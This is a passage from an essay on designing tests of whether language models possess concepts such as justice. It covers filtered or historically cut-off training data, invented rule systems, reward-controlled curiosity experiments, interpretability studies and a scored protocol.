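Developers already withhold some subjects from training data for safety. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed texts about dangerous biology before training, and the resulting model did badly on questions about it. They then gave the model extensive practice with multiple-choice questions on other subjects, in case the format was unfamiliar. It still did significantly worse than an unfiltered model, so it seemed to lack the knowledge.

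Other researchers train models only on text written before a certain date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used text from before 1913. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model trained on English text from before 1931. Both training sets still include discussion of "soul" and "justice", which people had written about for centuries, but such models could be tested on ideas that came later.

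For example, Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in a 1944 book. A tester could take a model whose training data ends before then, describe two campaigns that kill equally many people, one at random and one meant to wipe out a particular people, and ask how they differ. The tester could then ask whether taking away all of a people's children, to raise them as members of another people, belongs with the first campaign or the second. The United Nations counted this as genocide in 1948, even if nobody is killed. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), the Ranke-4B family of models has cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946, so testers could compare models from before and after Lemkin's book.

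Anyone rebuilding the tests would first have to rule out leaks of later material into the model's training. Levine and colleagues found that talkie could give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later facts can get in through wrongly dated documents or modern introductions to old books. The team took its first sample dialogues from sources such as etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, but then used a current Claude model to judge talkie's replies. An earlier version replied in lists after this training.

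### Supplying a new notion

No model can have read about a notion that somebody invented this morning. Suppose a tester makes up the "quend" and explains that quends exist to stop people from taking the credit for what others began. It has four rules:

1. Whoever finishes something that another person began comes under a quend towards that person.
2. Someone under a quend must not praise the work in the beginner's hearing.
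3. If the work breaks, the quend passes to whoever repairs it.
4. A quend ends only when the beginner praises the work aloud.

Ana begins a wall and Ben finishes it, so Ben is under a quend. He looks no different, which makes a quend non-sensible in the narrow meaning. Then a storm damages the wall and Ana repairs it, so she is now under a quend towards herself. Only her own praise can end it, but she must not praise the wall in her own hearing.

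The tester asks the model to look for problems in the rules, without mentioning repairs. A good answer would find Ana's difficulty and fix the rules, perhaps by saying that a quend lapses when it comes back to the beginner, as a debt does when the debtor inherits it. Abolishing the second rule would also remove the conflict, but would defeat the purpose of quends. The tester can then ask whether someone who finishes another person's joke comes under a quend. The rules don't define what counts as a work, so the model has to argue from their purpose.

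Passing would require doing this for many newly invented notions. A model that applied each rule correctly but never noticed that the rules conflict would fail. Some people would fail too, so the test needs human participants for comparison.

The main objection is that people have written at length about debts, promises and the rules of games, and a model could adapt what it learned from that writing. But lawyers also understand new legal notions through old ones. A program that manipulates symbols might also find Ana's difficulty once somebody had translated the rules for it, but it wouldn't translate them itself or comment on the joke. These objections make a pass weaker evidence, but not worthless.

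A related experiment, *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026), shows how to keep invented concepts from being real ones under new names. It builds fictional concepts from relations found in real ones, such as what a thing is part of or made of, and keeps only one answer for each relation. These concepts are sets of facts to learn and contain no rules that could conflict.

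Levine and colleagues came closer when they showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and had them write new ones. The models improved slowly with size, but every correct program was either a single line or a small change to an example. Given a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, talkie changed a plus sign to a minus to make one that moves the letters back. The team says this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. However, the models had 100 attempts at each problem, so a single changed sign could have been luck.

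### Taking away the reward

Szeider's agents had no task, but they were instructed to explore, and their developers had already trained them to please users. A stricter test would control the training too. Researchers could start from a model with no chat training and teach three copies to use tools and send messages. One copy would earn rewards for useful questions, another would earn the same reward whether it asked or not, and the third would lose a little reward whenever it asked. The researchers would then leave each copy without a task, near something puzzling and someone who could explain it.

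If the number of questions simply followed the training, the copies would fail the test. If even the copy that had learned to expect a loss kept asking, preferred questions that had answers, and stopped when it got them, reward would be a poor explanation, and the copy would meet George's standard for motive about as well as an animal could.

Such tests are hard to rebuild because training a model to continue human text already rewards it for asking questions wherever somebody in the text asked one. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on chess games but switched off the training signal for replies to check, while leaving those moves in the games for the models to read. It could help to treat questions the same way, so that a model reads plenty of questions and answers but is never trained to write a question.

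The chess results also suggest that this wouldn't remove the influence completely. One model that had received no signal for replies to check gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check. Among legal replies, though, its top choice matched the move played in 64 per cent of positions, compared with 68 per cent for a normally trained model and 30 per cent by chance. It had learned much of the skill from the rest of the game. Similarly, a model might learn to ask questions from sentences such as "she wondered where he had gone".

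A failure would again show little, since training could stop a system from asking even if it did want to know. The test need not exclude systems that have ever been rewarded for curiosity, because evolution and parents reward it in children, but it must ensure that nothing rewards the particular question.

### Looking inside

Block's imaginary machine would pass any conversational test, but a tester who looked inside it would find no component that carries a notion from one case to another. In a real model, the tester would look for such a component.

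Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) show how to do this with good controls in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally, and others in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. The researchers had five people check the pairs, then copied the activity of one model component from one phrase to the other and measured how much the model's verdict changed.

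A system would pass the test for "unjust" if a single component affected its verdicts about shares of cake, whole-class punishments and evictions, but not its verdicts about conduct that is only rude or unwise. It would fail if it had a separate component for each kind of case, or if the component responded only to the word "unjust".

Liga and colleagues tested 14 models with up to 14 billion weights, much smaller than the leading ones. In all of them, the components that influenced moral verdicts had about as much influence on verdicts about the other norms. On a separate set of moral scenarios, removing these components reduced the difference in verdicts between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for random components of the same type. Another kind of internal pattern had seemed to respond to morality but mostly responded to the word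 "morally". The models could still identify the standard at stake 81 to 92 per cent of the time.

So these models have something that supports evaluation across many cases, but the study found nothing comparable that is specific to morality, let alone justice. This doesn't show that they lack the notion of justice. Psychologists disagree about whether people have separate machinery for moral judgement, and nobody would conclude that people lack the notion if they turned out to have no such machinery.

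The tester has to change what happens inside the model, because merely reading it can mislead. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that different areas of morality have distinct internal patterns, and that these patterns share a part that a set of non-moral concepts lacked. But Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that something much simpler can yield similar results. He used fixed lists of numbers, one list per word, that record which words tend to appear together. Averaging the lists for the words in a story identified emotions fairly well, even in stories written to avoid naming them. His criticism doesn't apply to experiments that change a model's activity and observe the effect.

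These tests are no longer purely behavioural, because two systems that gave the same answers to everything could get different results. The tester would also need a theory of what a concept looks like inside a system. Udell and Schwitzgebel point out that looking inside is therefore not neutral between theories, though they think it could add a good deal to a test based on questions. George would have particular trouble with looking inside, since she believes concepts are entirely separate from matter.

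### A protocol for "justice"

A full test for "justice" could combine these methods.

**Removing words.** *MOKA* (2023) merged two dictionaries of moral language into a list of 891 words, which would make a good start. The tester should check that it covers words like "deserve", "owe", "entitled", "cheat" and "blame". *What are They Thinking?* (2026) removed every word with a given stem, such as "democra" for democracy. Doing this with "just" would also remove the "just" in "just now", so the tester needs a program that can distinguish between senses of a word, such as "fair" in "fair share" and "fair hair".

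**Removing passages.** A story can be about injustice without using any word on the list. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) screened text for an animal's name and related words, then had a language model judge whether the remaining text contained any reference to the animal, "however subtle". It also ran the judge on control text to measure how often it raised false alarms. Here the judge would look for any suggestion that someone did or didn't get what they should. This would remove most law reports, sermons and school stories, and much of the news. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models can learn from short passages within documents, so the tester should also cut a complaint about a greedy guest from a cookery book, but can keep the recipes.

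The system still has to understand the questions, so the tester should keep arithmetic, many sentences with "if" and "because", and plain accounts of people who want, make, take, give and lose things.

The tester trains one model on the filtered text and a second, identical model on text with the same amount cut at random. If the second model can't do the task either, the task is too hard for a model of that size. Ordinary chat training would reintroduce notions of fairness, so the sample replies used in that training should contain only words from the filtered text, as Luo and colleagues did when they limited their model's sample replies to the vocabulary of its historical sources.

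**Asking.** The model reads three short stories and says which two belong together:

- Mara catches ten fish, and Tom takes eight of them while she sleeps.
- A captain sends the whole crew to bed without supper because one sailor lost a rope.
- Mara catches ten fish, and a gull takes eight of them while she sleeps.

Judged by their words, the two fish stories belong together, but the first two stories describe injustices and the gull story describes only bad luck. The tester should use only trios in which matching stories by Barenholtz's word lists gives the wrong pair. A model could still solve this trio by noticing that people did the harm in the first two stories, so in another trio Tom takes eight fish, which is fair because Mara had promised them to him. In others, the odd story out is about something rude or unwise rather than unjust.

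The model then explains its choice, makes up a word for what the two stories share, and uses it on new cases. Next, the tester raises objections. The model should change its judgement of the first story if the tester adds that the sleeping Mara had promised Tom the fish, but not if the tester adds that Tom is tall. Finally, the tester teaches the model the word "unjust" with corrected examples.

| Stage | How to score it | Suggested pass |
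|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 60 trios, one point each | 30 points, which guessing would reach less than once in a hundred tries |
| Explaining | Judges who don't know which system is answering use its new word, as it explained it, to classify 20 more stories | 15 correct |
| Objections | 20 good ones and 20 bad ones | Accepts 15 good ones and rejects 15 bad ones |
| Teaching | Number of examples needed to learn "unjust", and to learn an arbitrary label of equal difficulty | Clearly fewer for "unjust" |

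Fixing the figures in advance matters more than their exact values. The comparison in the last row comes from Marosi and Antal. When they restored the training signal for replies to check, their models learned the skill from less than 1 per cent of the data a new model needed. Their models needed between 2.4 and 16 times as much data to learn a scrambled version of the rule as to learn the true one, although the two were equally hard for new models. The earlier training had therefore prepared the models for the real rule in particular. If a filtered model learned "unjust" much faster than an arbitrary label, it would already have had much of the notion before anyone taught it the word.

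### Traces and teachers

Even careful filtering would leave traces. A list that removed "blame" might leave "sorry", which people usually say when somebody has a complaint. Marosi and Antal also trained chess models only on games without any checks. At the first check of a new game, these models gave the move actually played the top rank among the legal replies in 65 to 68 per cent of games, almost as often as fully trained models did. *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) makes the opposite complaint about Schneider and Turner's test, that it may be impossible to give a system a rich enough vocabulary without the philosophy, science and literature that discuss consciousness.

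Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from traces. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes models that judged sentences of a certain construction nearly as well after researchers had filtered the training text to remove every example of it. But *Under the Influence* (2026) discusses a study in which researchers added made-up words to the text. Models learned how such a word behaves from direct examples, but not from indirect evidence. Some of the success with filtered text may therefore come from examples that the filters missed.

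But using traces isn't always cheating. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones, and the model could then say that the city was Paris, though no single document contained the answer. A model that worked out a notion of justice from apologies and quarrels over fish would also be doing more than repeating what somebody wrote. The tester could measure how much the model depended on these traces by training a series of models, each on text with more of the related words removed, and seeing how quickly the scores fell.

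People don't form such notions without help either. The girl who complained about her teacher had learned "unfair" from other people, and her father corrected her when she misused it. A child who knew only recipes and plain accounts of fishing might well sort the stories by fish. The first three stages therefore require more of a model than anyone requires of a person, and failing them would be weak evidence that it can't think.

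The teaching stage is a fairer comparison. Suppose the model fails until the tester has corrected it on thirty stories about shares of food, and then it objects to the captain who punished the whole crew. The girl did roughly the same. The model had help, and some of its answers may imitate the corrections, but the tester has a list of all thirty corrections and can check whether any was about punishment.
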